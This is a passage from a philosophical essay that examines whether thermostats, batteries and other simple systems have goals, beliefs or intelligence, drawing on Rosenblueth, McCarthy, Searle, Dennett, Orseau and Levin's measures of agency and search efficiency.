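The thermostat gets back to its end state in a different way. Its strip measures the room's temperature by bending as the temperature changes. The dial sets the position of the contact so that the strip touches it when the room is colder than the target. Energy then flows from a separate supply and raises the temperature, which had been falling. The marble and the stone have no such supply, so the marble uses up the energy of the push and the stone loses heat it already had.

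An engineer can test for this difference by interfering with the system. Turning the dial from 20 °C to 22 °C changes the temperature at which the room settles without changing the heater, the walls or the weather. Cutting the wire between the strip and the heater ends the correction but leaves both parts working. The marble and bowl have no such connection to cut, and moving the marble's resting place means tilting or reshaping the bowl. The stone settles at whatever temperature the room has.

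Some devices fall in between. Certain ceramic heating elements conduct less well as they get hotter, so they draw less power when warm and more when a draught cools them. They hold a fairly steady temperature using energy from the mains, but the same piece of ceramic both senses and heats, and no separate part represents a target. So the boundary of feedback control is probably blurred, but the marble and the stone are well outside it.

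### Purpose as feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is the best-known attempt to explain purpose by feedback. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

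Rosenblueth and colleagues define behaviour as any change in an object, relative to its surroundings, that an observer could detect from outside. They then classify it with a series of questions, each of which applies only if the answer to the one before was yes:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy? | Active | Passive, like a thrown stone or a soaring bird |
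| Can an observer interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful | Purposeless, like a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal correct the behaviour on the way? | Feedback, like a target-seeking torpedo | No feedback, like a snake's strike at a frog |
| Does the behaviour anticipate where the goal will be? | Predictive, like a cat heading off a mouse | Non-predictive, like an amoeba following a source |

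The cat only has to anticipate the mouse's path, but someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to anticipate both the target's path and the stone's. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that people may differ from other mammals partly in how many levels of prediction they can manage.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A clock has no goal in this sense because its movement, though orderly, isn't heading for any final condition. A gun may serve the purposes of the person who fires it, but reaching a target is not part of how the gun itself works. Pursuing a goal requires negative feedback, which reduces the error. An amplifier that feeds part of its output back to strengthen its input has positive feedback, which doesn't correct errors.

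This account removes an old objection to teleological explanations, which explain things by their purpose. The objection was that they seemed to let a future event cause an earlier one. The present gap between the room's temperature and the setting switches the heater on, so the explanation doesn't need the room's future warmth to cause anything.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also applied their account to patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it approaches the mouth, and the water spills. A machine that follows a moving light can fail in the same way if it overcorrects each error. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The comparison supports their view that the same analysis of behaviour applies to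 animals and machines.

A thermostat with its heater is active, purposeful and controlled by feedback, but not predictive. A shadow is passive, since its energy comes from the sun. A battery is active but, like a clock, has no obvious goal.

The hot stone is harder to exclude. It is active because it gives out its own stored heat, and it reaches a definite relation to something else when it cools to the temperature of the room. It also cools faster the further it is from that temperature, so the size of the "error" seems to control what it does. Rosenblueth and colleagues could answer that the stone receives no signal from the goal. But their method ignores an object's internal structure, and without looking at that structure, a signal is hard to tell from any other influence.

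Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, criticised the definitions as too broad. He pointed out that under them even a perfectly still object "behaves" if other things move around it. "Correlation" was left undefined, so he gave it its ordinary meaning of standing in some mutual relation. That excludes almost nothing. For example, a battery that goes flat just as a kettle boils has reached a final condition in a definite relation to another event.

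Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, that Taylor objected "emphatically" to almost everything in their earlier paper. Their main example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, is a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls replaced the human driver.

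This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a machine cannot pursue anything. It is a weaker reply to Taylor, because the car is a clear case of pursuit, and the problem with the definition is that it admits so many unclear ones. The two cars also need to behave alike only during the chase. If the man runs into a shop, a human driver might get out, wait round the corner or change their mind. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* says that feedback explains how a system approaches a target it already has, but not how one of several possible targets comes to matter.

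### McCarthy's three beliefs

The narrower idea of control by negative feedback is enough to give the thermostat a modest goal. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy went further and argued that it also has three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. With the settings above, these correspond to temperatures below 19.5 °C, above 20.5 °C and in between. In his account, the thermostat's goal is that the room should be OK, and when it believes otherwise, it sends a message to the furnace.

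McCarthy ascribed nothing more to the thermostat. On his account, it has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs. It also does not understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of that phrase belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so conveys the same information as it would about a person. Whether it is useful is a separate matter. He considered a computer program whose full text is available, so that someone could in principle predict its behaviour by simulating it, and gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs to it anyway:

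- The program's exact state at a given moment is usually hidden, and beliefs may be the easiest way to express what we do know about it.
- A simulation may be a billion times too slow, or may require facts about the surroundings that nobody has.
- Beliefs can support general conclusions that no finite number of simulations would establish.
- Beliefs may be easier to understand than the program's text.
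- The designer probably had something like them in mind, so they can help someone find a fault.
- A difference in beliefs may be the best way to describe how two programs differ.

Most of these reasons are weak for a thermostat, and McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to one to understand it. He chose it because such a simple case shows clearly what ascribing a belief involves, and partly to provoke people who thought the practice was sloppy. He also gave a more serious reason, which is that the same three beliefs describe all thermostats, even though they measure and represent temperature in many different ways.

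The other practical use is in repairs. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house got too hot, he wondered whether the thermostat there mistakenly believed it was cold, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. In fact, a stuck valve had prevented a controller from shutting off the hot water. He would also say that a thermostat still knows the room is cold after someone cuts its wires to the furnace, because saying so would help a repairer find the fault.

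McCarthy did not think that whether a machine has beliefs depends on its number of parts, since a car is more complicated than a thermostat but it is hard to say what a car believes. He also acknowledged that his six reasons all concern limits on what people can find out and work out. They show that talking about a machine's beliefs can be useful, but this does not establish that the machine has any. Sailors find it useful to talk about the sun rising, even though the apparent motion comes from the Earth's rotation.

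### Searle's objection and McCarthy's answer

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, treated McCarthy's view as a warning. The article is best known for a thought experiment in which Searle sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols. His answers convince people outside that he knows Chinese, although he understands none of it. He concluded that running a program is never enough to produce understanding.

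John Searle wrote that the study of the mind starts from such facts as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies them is false. He thought that if the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs, most of the other machines in the room must have them too, including the telephone and the light switch. Mind would then be everywhere, and psychologists could not explain what distinguishes a mind from a thermostat or a liver.

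Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood English well, French less well, German less still, and Chinese not at all. But he thought his car and his adding machine understood nothing, and that saying an automatic door "knows" when to open is a metaphor, one we use naturally because our tools serve our purposes. Strong gradualists need to refute his view that understanding comes in degrees but some things have none at all.

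McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never claimed that all machinery has beliefs. He said that light switches and telephones do not, because nobody's knowledge of them is best expressed that way, but that knowledge of a thermostat sometimes is. For example, a parent can tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and the child will correctly expect the furnace to shut off. McCarthy compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to describe empty sets and sets with one member, but mathematicians include 0 and 1 because the system works better with them.

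McCarthy seems right that his view doesn't attribute minds to everything, since a light switch, for example, has no reading that could be wrong. But the comparison with zero doesn't help a gradualist much, because a bowl with zero apples has no apples. A theory of belief could include the thermostat as its simplest case without implying that the thermostat has a small amount of what people have.

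Searle said he was asserting his starting point without arguing for it, and a gradualist will not grant it. His description of real beliefs is more helpful. They can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. They also have a direction of fit, since a belief ought to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world matches it. The thermostat has a crude version of both directions, because its strip ought to match the room's temperature and its heater brings the room to the temperature set on the dial. But it can't hesitate or be dogmatic, because it has no other information to weigh or ignore.

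### Dennett's lectern

Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that belief is perfectly objective, but that people can detect it only by taking the intentional stance. They treat a system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics, and the design stance, which assumes that a thing will do what it was built for. Most people use the design stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

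Dennett claims that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour. The stance works on people nearly all the time, and also on clams, chess computers and, to a lesser extent, thermostats.

The obvious worry about predicting a thermostat's behaviour from beliefs and desires is that the method works on everything. Dennett's example was the lectern in his lecture room. If it believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, it should stay put, which it does. Dennett replied that this prediction adds nothing, because everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The same applies to saying that a battery wants to go flat or that a shadow wants to avoid the sun.

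The strategy may work slightly better on the battery than on the lectern, because Dennett allowed that it works a little even on lightning. An electrician had told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best. Someone could also say that a battery's current wants the easiest route between the terminals. But if a one-ohm wire and a nine-ohm wire both connect the terminals, a tenth of the current takes the nine-ohm wire. Ohm's law gives this figure, while the supposed desire wrongly suggests that all the current will take the one-ohm wire.

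### Whether belief depends on the observer

One objection to Dennett's account is that it makes having beliefs depend on who is observing. People may need to think in terms of beliefs because they aren't clever enough to do the physics. Robert Nozick raised this objection with Dennett by imagining Martians who could calculate the motion of every particle, and so predict people as easily as a good engineer predicts a thermostat. It seems that, to the Martians, people would have no beliefs.

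Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something real. They might predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he ordered 500 shares in General Motors. But unless they saw that countless other movements, by him or by others, would have had the same effect on the market, they would miss a pattern that exists whether or not anyone notices it. Similarly, suppose a woman on the telephone agrees that her husband will bring his boss home for dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. A person who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian could make the same prediction only by tracing every turn and near-collision on the way.

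Dennett therefore thinks that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact. In cases such as self-deception, there may be no fact about exactly what a person believes, but if two interpretations work equally well, that is also an objective fact about the person.

The reply is convincing for people, but it gives only a little support to the claim that a thermostat has beliefs. A Martian who calculated the motion of every atom in a metal strip could still miss that an electronic sensor would keep the room just as warm. This is a real pattern, and McCarthy noticed it. But the design stance also captures it, since "this device turns the heater on below 19.5 °C" describes both kinds of thermostat without mentioning beliefs.

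Jonathan Bennett raised a related difficulty in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all of that behaviour and nothing else. Saying that the animal wants food therefore unifies facts that physiology explains separately. One mechanism explains every time a thermostat switches the heater on or off, so saying that the thermostat wants warmth does not unify separate facts in this way.

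### Enriching the thermostat

Dennett agreed that a simple thermostat barely has beliefs about anything. The same mechanism, connected to different parts, could control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train. We can say only that it believes some quantity is too high or too low. Its states concern a particular room's temperature only because someone has attached it to a wall in that room and connected it to the boiler.

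He then imagined engineers improving the thermostat with an eye that can spot people shivering and an ear that can hear them say they are cold. They add some geography, so that it can conclude it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the draught-proofing. After each addition, fewer other jobs would suit the device, and it becomes harder to interpret its states as being about water or trains. Eventually only one interpretation fits in practice, though others always remain possible in principle, and we then say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this room.

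Dennett insists that there is "no magic moment" in this series. People are at the far end, with so many connections to their surroundings that almost any change in those surroundings would change their state. He regards the difference as one of degree, but says it is so great that understanding a thermostat helps very little in understanding a person.

His series is good evidence that having beliefs is a matter of degree. But like the series from egg to adult, it does not include the battery, which has no belief-like state that an engineer's additions could make more specific.

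### Comparing agents with devices

Dennett did not say how to measure whether the intentional stance is worth using. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice into a statistical comparison. They describe a "device" by a rule that gives its next action from what has happened so far. They describe an "agent" by a goal, and work out which actions would best achieve it, allowing for some mistakes. The probability that a system is an agent is then

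P(agent) = *G* / (*D* + *G*).

Here *G* is the average probability of the observed actions under the agent descriptions, and *D* is the average under the device descriptions. The formula assumes that the two kinds of description are equally likely at the start. If *G* were 1 in 1,000 and *D* were 1 in 9,000, the system would have a 90 per cent probability of being an agent.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The only possible goals were the four balloons. A device rule specified one of four moves for each of 24 situations, which depended on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. There are about 280 trillion such rules. Their results, converted into approximate odds, were:

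| Path | Better described as | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Heading for one balloon, then going to another | Agent | About 700 trillion to 1 |
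| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

These results mostly match what people would say, but they depend on which descriptions the method includes. When Orseau and colleagues did not allow the goal to change, the path that switched between balloons fitted the device descriptions far better. Staying close to walls was not one of the possible goals, which helped make the wall-follower look like a device. Neither kind of description predicted the random path better than guessing.

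The odds also do not measure how intelligent a system is. The clumsy route to the blue balloon got much higher odds than the direct route to the magenta one, partly because it was longer and gave the method more evidence. The probability that a battery is an agent need not reach zero, but this does not support strong gradualism. A small probability of being an agent does not make the battery an agent to a small degree, just as a 1 per cent chance that a coin is a forgery does not make it 1 per cent forged.

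Orseau and colleagues placed the thermostat on a "knife edge" between device and agent, though they did not run their method on one. One can describe it as a device that starts heating below a certain temperature, or as an agent that keeps the room close to a certain temperature, and neither description is much simpler. In one version of their method, each extra binary digit in a description halves that description's initial weight. If both descriptions predicted the thermostat's behavior perfectly but the agent description was three digits longer, the probability that the thermostat is an agent would be 1 in 9. If the lengths were equal, it would be 1 in 2. A falling stone is a clearer case, because physics gives its curved path directly and a desire to reach the ground does not explain the curve.

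A system that only reacts to its inputs can still be better described as having goals than as a device. For example, part of the Go program AlphaGo can choose good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that part would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts much of what it does.

Later researchers have disagreed about how far this approach can go. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues used only small grids, and tries a related method in more complex settings. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) argues that researchers should study thermostats even if sceptics are right that they lack something essential to agency. It also reports that someone can consistently interpret a system as updating beliefs on new evidence if the system meets fairly weak formal conditions. *Formalising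 the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether agents can be distinguished from non-agents even in principle, since the same system usually allows many interpretations. If so many systems can be interpreted as having beliefs, then the existence of such an interpretation is weak evidence of a mind, as with Putnam's labels. Dennett's requirement that the interpretation improve predictions is harder to meet.

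### Control and intelligence

The thermostat has a state that varies with the room, a setting that does not, and a supply of energy that it turns on and off according to the difference between the two. The bare battery and the shadow have none of these. This distinction depends on how the parts are connected rather than what they are made of. Many phone batteries have the same chemistry as a bare battery but also contain a small circuit that measures the voltage and cuts off the current before the voltage falls low enough to damage the cell. That circuit gives the battery a simple kind of control.

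If intelligence is control, the thermostat has a little and the bare battery and the shadow still have none, which does not help strong gradualists. There are also reasons to think that control is not enough. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* describes a textbook classification by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which the thermostat is a "simple reflex agent" that applies a fixed rule to what it senses now. A robot vacuum cleaner that keeps track of where it has been ranks higher. Above that is a robot taxi that compares routes before it sets off, and then one that also weighs up time, cost and comfort. Making the thermostat more accurate, so that it switched on at 19.9 °C and off at 20.1 °C, would not move it up this scale. Dennett's thermostat likewise became a believer because engineers gave it new abilities, not because it kept the room at a steadier temperature.

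The thermostat therefore has a goal in a minimal sense, and it is sometimes convenient to say that it has beliefs, though even Levin warns against attributing hopes to it. Its behavior seems better described as control than as intelligence. If a window is open and the room is stuck at 16 °C, the thermostat keeps the heater on all night, whereas a person could work out where the heat was going and shut the window.

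## Levin's continuum from molecules to minds, and the view that it stops at life

A person who wants a warmer room can turn up a thermostat without knowing how it works, but changing when a wind-up clock chimes requires opening it and altering the mechanism. Michael Levin thinks differences like this show how much of a mind a system has.

Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, arranged systems along what he calls an axis of persuadability. A system's place on it depends on which way of changing its behaviour works best:

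| Best way to change the behaviour | Example | What one has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Rewire the parts | A mechanical clock | How the parts work, in detail |
| Reset the target | A thermostat | How to read and change the setting |
| Train it with rewards and punishments | A pigeon | What the animal will work for |
| Give it reasons | A person | What would convince them |

The person in the garden is at the far end of the continuum because a friend can stop them from bending down to smell a plastic rose by telling them it is plastic. The battery belongs with the clock because we can change how it discharges only by interfering with its chemistry or circuit.

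Levin thinks that only experiments can settle where a system belongs on the continuum, whatever it is made of and whether it evolved or was manufactured. A trainer who knows nothing about the brain can use rewards to teach a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts, but nobody today could get the same result by controlling the bird's nerve cells one at a time. A thermos flask keeps soup hot and lemonade cold, but Levin does not say that it knows which to do. No theory of what the flask knows predicts its behaviour better than thermodynamics does.

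Someone who places a system too low on Levin's axis will try to micromanage it when training would have worked, while placing it too high leads to attributing "hopes and dreams to thermostats", which doesn't help anyone predict or control them. Within those limits, Levin would drop the quotation marks from a sentence like "the thermostat 'knows' the room is cold", because in his view the only difference between knowing and "knowing" is how useful the word is for dealing with the system.

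How people can influence a system doesn't always show how capable it is. In the 1990s a chess program could beat almost anyone, but people had to edit the program to change its style of play, whereas a researcher can train a honeybee with sugar water. Levin doesn't treat the axis as a single ranking, though, and he also compares systems by the size of their goals. A bacterium's goals concern its immediate surroundings over a short time. A dog can plan further, but it cannot care what will happen in the next town in two weeks. People can work for things that will happen after they die.

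Besides the argument from egg to adult, Levin has another argument against drawing lines. Engineers can connect living brain cells to robots in any proportion, and no percentage of living cells seems to be the point where real thinking starts. Like the paradox of the heap, this supports a blurred boundary but doesn't show that nothing lies beyond it.

Levin leaves open whether the continuum has a true zero. He suggests that a minimal agent would need to be unpredictable and able to pursue goals, and that even single particles meet both conditions to some degree, because quantum mechanics makes them unpredictable and the principle of least action gives them goals. Physicists can find a thrown ball's path by comparing possible paths between its start and end points and using a quantity called the action to choose one, as if the ball were aiming for the end point. But they get the same path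 by calculating the forces from moment to moment, so treating the ball as having a goal doesn't improve the prediction. The ball therefore fails the test that Levin applied to the thermos, and so does the battery.

### Measuring intelligence as search efficiency

Search efficiency is an attempt to replace such judgements with a number. Chis-Ciure and Levin define it as

*K* = log₁₀(blind cost ÷ actual cost).

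A score of 0 means the system does no better than chance. Before calculating a score, a researcher has to specify a "problem space" with five parts: the possible states, the moves between them and the resources each move takes, the moves that are physically impossible, a way of ranking the states, and a limit on how far ahead the system can look. The blind searcher has the same moves, and each takes the same resources, but it chooses among them at random.

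A small invented case shows how this works. A beetle stands at the closed end of a gutter, three steps from a crumb. It smells the crumb and walks straight there in three steps. A blind walker goes one step forward or back at random, except at the closed end, where it can only go forward. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the average number of steps it still needs when it is three, two and one steps from the crumb. Then

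*a* = 1 + *b*, *b* = 1 + (*a* + *c*)/2 and *c* = 1 + *b*/2.

The solution is *a* = 9, *b* = 8 and *c* = 5. The beetle therefore needs 3 steps where the blind walker needs 9, and *K* = log₁₀ 3, or about 0.48.

A blind walker in this gutter needs *n*² steps on average to reach a crumb *n* steps away. The beetle scores 1 when the crumb is 10 steps away and 2 when it is 100 steps away, although it follows the smell in the same way. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that *K* corrects for the difficulty of the task because blind search and the agent's search both take more steps in a larger space. But the blind walker's step count grows faster than the beetle's, so the same beetle seems more intelligent in a longer gutter.

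Their calculation for an amoeba has the same feature. A cell of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* follows a chemical called cyclic AMP to a patch of food 100 micrometres away, about ten times its length. Wandering cells spread out at 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. Dividing the square of the distance by this rate gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds for a blind search. Chis-Ciure and Levin put the real journey at about 100 seconds, so the amoeba is 150 to 200 times faster than a blind search and *K* is 2.2 to 2.3. If the food were one cell length away and the amoeba moved at the same speed, *K* would be about 1.2.

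The inputs are also rough. Chis-Ciure and Levin point out that another common formula for random walks halves the blind time, which lowers *K* by 0.3. A journey of 100 seconds implies a speed of 60 micrometres a minute, but biologists usually measure speeds nearer 10, which would make *K* about 1.5. The cell may also be moving towards other amoebae rather than food, since starving amoebae use cyclic AMP mainly to find one another, but this would not change its score.

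Barium chloride blocks channels that flatworms' cells need, and within three days it destroys the heads of about 83 per cent of worms. The worms then grow new heads that tolerate barium, which are complete by day 37. Flatworms do not meet barium in the wild, so they probably did not evolve a specific response to it. In the new heads, about 2,700 genes differ from their usual level of activity, out of some 138,000 coding sequences.

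To estimate how long a blind search would take, Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm has to change a specific ten of these 2,700 genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. If each of the worm's roughly 100,000 stem cells tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, or 190 billion billion years. The real worm takes about 3.2 million seconds, so *K* is about 21.

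They call this baseline conservative, because the worm might have to find the right genes among many more than 2,700. But it also greatly favors the worm by assuming that the blind searcher must try every combination, as if only one worked. If one combination in a million worked, a blind search would finish about a million times sooner and *K* would fall to about 15. If each of the ten changes helped a little by itself, cells that tried one gene each and kept whatever helped could get through all 2,700 in the first 30 hours. That is faster than the real worm, and *K* measured against that search would be about −1.5. Such a search isn't blind, because it uses feedback, but it doesn't take much intelligence.

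Levin suggests that the worm's cells may treat barium like more familiar disturbances and reuse an old response. If so, much of the search happened during the worm's evolution, before the experiment. The recovery would still be remarkable, but 21 would be a poor measure of how much problem-solving the worm did in those 37 days.

### Scoring a marble and a battery

If someone tilts the gutter and replaces the beetle with a marble, the marble rolls straight to the bottom. If the bottom counts as its goal and the roll as ten steps, the marble scores 1 against a walker that goes up or down at random, the same as the beetle did over that distance. But a marble can't roll uphill by itself. If uphill moves count as forbidden, the random walker can only go down too, and the marble scores 0. The score depends on whether gravity is part of the problem or part of the marble's way of solving it.

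A small ridge across the gutter distinguishes the beetle from the marble better. The beetle climbs over it, but the marble stops behind it for good, so the marble's score is minus infinity. This is worse than chance, because a random walker able to climb the ridge would eventually get past it. The result fits a definition of intelligence that Chis-Ciure and Levin take from William James, which is reaching a fixed goal by varying means. They also define intelligence as reaching goals despite unforeseen obstacles, but their amoeba calculation includes no obstacle.

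The battery's score depends just as much on the assumptions. Suppose the battery takes six hours to run down, dropping one voltage interval an hour, and that its goal is to go flat. A voltage that drifted up or down at random would take 36 hours on average, so the battery scores log₁₀ 6, or about 0.78. But a bulb can't recharge a battery, and if upward moves are ruled out, the score is 0. If the goal is instead to keep the bulb lit for a ten-hour night, the battery never reaches it and scores minus infinity.

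Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that such choices change the result. A blind walk through the possible states of a small patch of brain could mean trying random connection strengths, random firing rates or random sequences of signals, and each would give a different *K*. They think the measure is valuable because researchers must state these choices to use it. That is an advantage over arguing about the word "intelligent", but because *K* depends on those choices, it can't settle whether a battery has a goal.

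*K* doesn't support strong gradualism either. Water molecules push a pollen grain about at random, so its motion is the blind search, and it scores exactly 0 whatever spot in the water someone chooses as its goal.

The idea of looking ahead has a similar problem. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate how far ahead the amoeba looks from the time cyclic AMP takes to spread across it, about a third of a second. For the flatworm, they use a six-hour stage in the growth of its stem cells. They admit that these are educated guesses. But a process can take time without involving any foresight, as when heat spreads through a stone.

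### Training models of gene networks

Levin has also looked for learning in systems smaller than a cell. A gene network is a set of genes whose products turn one another up or down. In *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022) asked whether such networks could learn as Pavlov's dogs did. The dogs salivated at the sight of food, and after hearing a bell at enough mealtimes, they salivated at the bell alone.

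They used 35 published computer models of genes, proteins and other molecules, with equations for how fast each molecule's level changes. In each model they chose one molecule to stand for the food, another for the bell and a third for the saliva. They used a trio only if the saliva molecule responded to changes in the food molecule but not to changes in the bell molecule. They then stimulated the food and bell molecules together and checked whether stimulating the bell molecule alone now produced the response. The connections in the network stayed the same throughout. They also tested for four other kinds of memory, the simplest of which is a response that continues after a single stimulus ends.

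Of the 35 models, 31 had some kind of memory, and three of the other four had fewer than four molecules. Most kinds of memory were rarer in 500 random networks with a similar structure. Random noise left most of the memories intact and increased the amount of memory by 20 per cent on average. But training a second association after the first wiped out both in every network.

Biswas and colleagues tried every possible trio of molecules, and a network of ten has 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 of them, so finding some memory somewhere in a network is less impressive than it sounds. The comparison with random networks, which they searched in the same way, is better evidence, and it suggests that evolution has favoured networks with memory. But memory was about equally common in networks from bacteria, plants and mammals, so having more of it at this level doesn't seem to make an organism cleverer.

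A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that the networks are only switches. *Improvement of the memory function of a mutual repression network* describes memory in cells as a circuit that a signal pushes from one stable state into another, where it stays after the signal has gone. Even the result that resembles Pavlov's has a simple mechanical counterpart. A doorbell could have two buttons, A and B, where A rings the bell and B does nothing. If someone presses both at once, a relay closes and permanently connects B to the bell. B then rings the bell by itself, much as Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at the sound of a bell alone.

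Biswas and colleagues would probably accept that this doorbell has a memory, since they say the same of a simple electronic latch. For them, a system has memory if past experience changes its future behaviour in specific ways. Some batteries might also meet this definition. If people repeatedly recharge a nickel-cadmium battery after using only part of its energy, it can start to lose voltage at the point where they usually recharged it, which engineers call a "memory effect". This is a fair use of the word, but it doesn't show whether the battery can solve a problem.

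These were also models of networks in isolation, and the evidence from living cells is weaker. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, a 2021 review by Loy and colleagues found that many experiments on associative learning in single-celled organisms had clear limitations, and that biologists had failed to replicate some of the results. Chis-Ciure and Levin welcome such corrections but remain optimistic about the field.

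### Causal emergence

Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025), in *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, found that training a network increases its causal emergence, which is roughly the degree to which the whole is more than the sum of its parts. The journal published an erratum in February 2026.

*Reconciling emergences* defines a feature of a whole system as causally emergent if it helps predict the system's future in a way that the parts, taken separately, do not. For example, two coins lie on a table, and every minute someone randomly either turns both over or leaves both alone. Seeing one coin's face doesn't help predict how either coin will lie a minute later. But if the coins match now, they will still match then, so whether they match is a causally emergent feature of the pair.

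Nobody would call the coins intelligent. *Engineering Emergence* (2025), which uses a related measure, reports that many systems, "even simple ones", have several levels of description that contribute to how they work. So a sceptic can agree that training makes a network more integrated and still ask what this has to do with a mind. A later study, *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models*, makes the link look weaker. It found that further stimuli can erase a network's memories without changing its connections, but the gains in causal emergence remain, so the measure doesn't track what the network remembers.

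*AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks*, also from Levin's group, describes a search program that explores which steady states a network can reach and keep when something disturbs it. Many networks have a wide range of them. That could help in choosing drugs, but simple physical systems can also have many steady states. A marble on a tray with many hollows can settle in any of them, and it returns to its hollow after a light tap.

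### Numbers that sort themselves

The simplest system in which Levin has looked for problem-solving is a list of numbers. In bubble sort, one of several standard methods for putting a list in order, a program goes along the list and swaps any two neighbours that are the wrong way round, until the whole list is in order. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) removed the central program and gave each number its own copy of the rule, which compared the number with its neighbours and swapped their places when necessary. They did this to imitate cells that arrange themselves in the right order in an embryo.

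They also "froze" some numbers, which then did not move when the rule required it. Lists in which each number followed its own rule had fewer mistakes than lists under central control. The bubble-sort version averaged no mistakes with one frozen number that others could still push aside, and 2.6 mistakes in a list of 100 with three.

Their more surprising claim is that the lists can delay gratification, which means moving away from a goal for a while to reach it later. James contrasted Romeo, who will climb a wall to reach Juliet, with iron filings that just press against a card separating them from a magnet. Zhang and colleagues measured progress by the share of numbers larger than the number to their left. Sometimes this share fell before it rose further. Their index is the rise minus the fall, divided by the fall, so a drop of 4 points followed by a gain of 5 gives 0.25. In bubble sort,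 the average index rose from 0.24 with no frozen numbers to 0.37 with three, and they concluded that the numbers backtrack more when something is in the way.

Whether the list ever goes backwards depends on how we measure progress. One measure counts the numbers that are larger than the number to their left. The list 2, 4, 1, 3 has two, 4 and 3. Bubble sort can swap the 4 and the 1, which gives 2, 1, 4, 3. Now only the 4 is larger than the number to its left, so by this measure the list has got worse. Another measure counts all the pairs in the wrong order, including pairs that are not next to each other. The first list has three (2 and 1, 4 and 1, 4 and 3) and the second has two. Every swap in bubble sort removes exactly one such pair, so by this measure the list never gets further from being sorted.

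A gradualist might answer that the same is true of a dog that runs round a fence to get to its dinner. Its straight-line distance from the bowl increases, but the distance it still has to run keeps getting shorter. That is a good reply, but the dog takes the long way because the fence is there, and would run straight to the bowl if someone took the fence away. The numbers follow the same rule whether or not any of them are frozen. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that the rules include no feedback and no check on whether a move has worked, so in that respect the list does less than a thermostat.

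They also mixed two sorting methods in one list, assigning one to each number at random. Numbers with the same method tended to cluster for a time, although nothing in the rules refers to a number's method. At the start, half the numbers had a neighbour of their own kind. In a mixture of bubble sort and selection sort, that share peaked at 72 per cent, compared with 65 per cent in a control where both kinds followed the same rule.

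The likely explanation is speed. Selection sort needed about 1,100 swaps to order a list, while bubble sort needed about 2,450. Fast runners in a marathon also end up near one another without intending to. Zhang and colleagues considered this explanation, and it fitted a further experiment in which lasting clusters formed only when a fast method was mixed with a slow one.

"There is no magic here, of course," they write, because everything the lists do follows from the rules. They still think it important that nobody had predicted the clusters, since people may be just as wrong about other systems they have built. A sceptic can accept that too, and it is a good reason to test simple systems before dismissing them. But surprising an expert is not a sign of intelligence, since the weather regularly surprises forecasters.

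### Starting the scale with life

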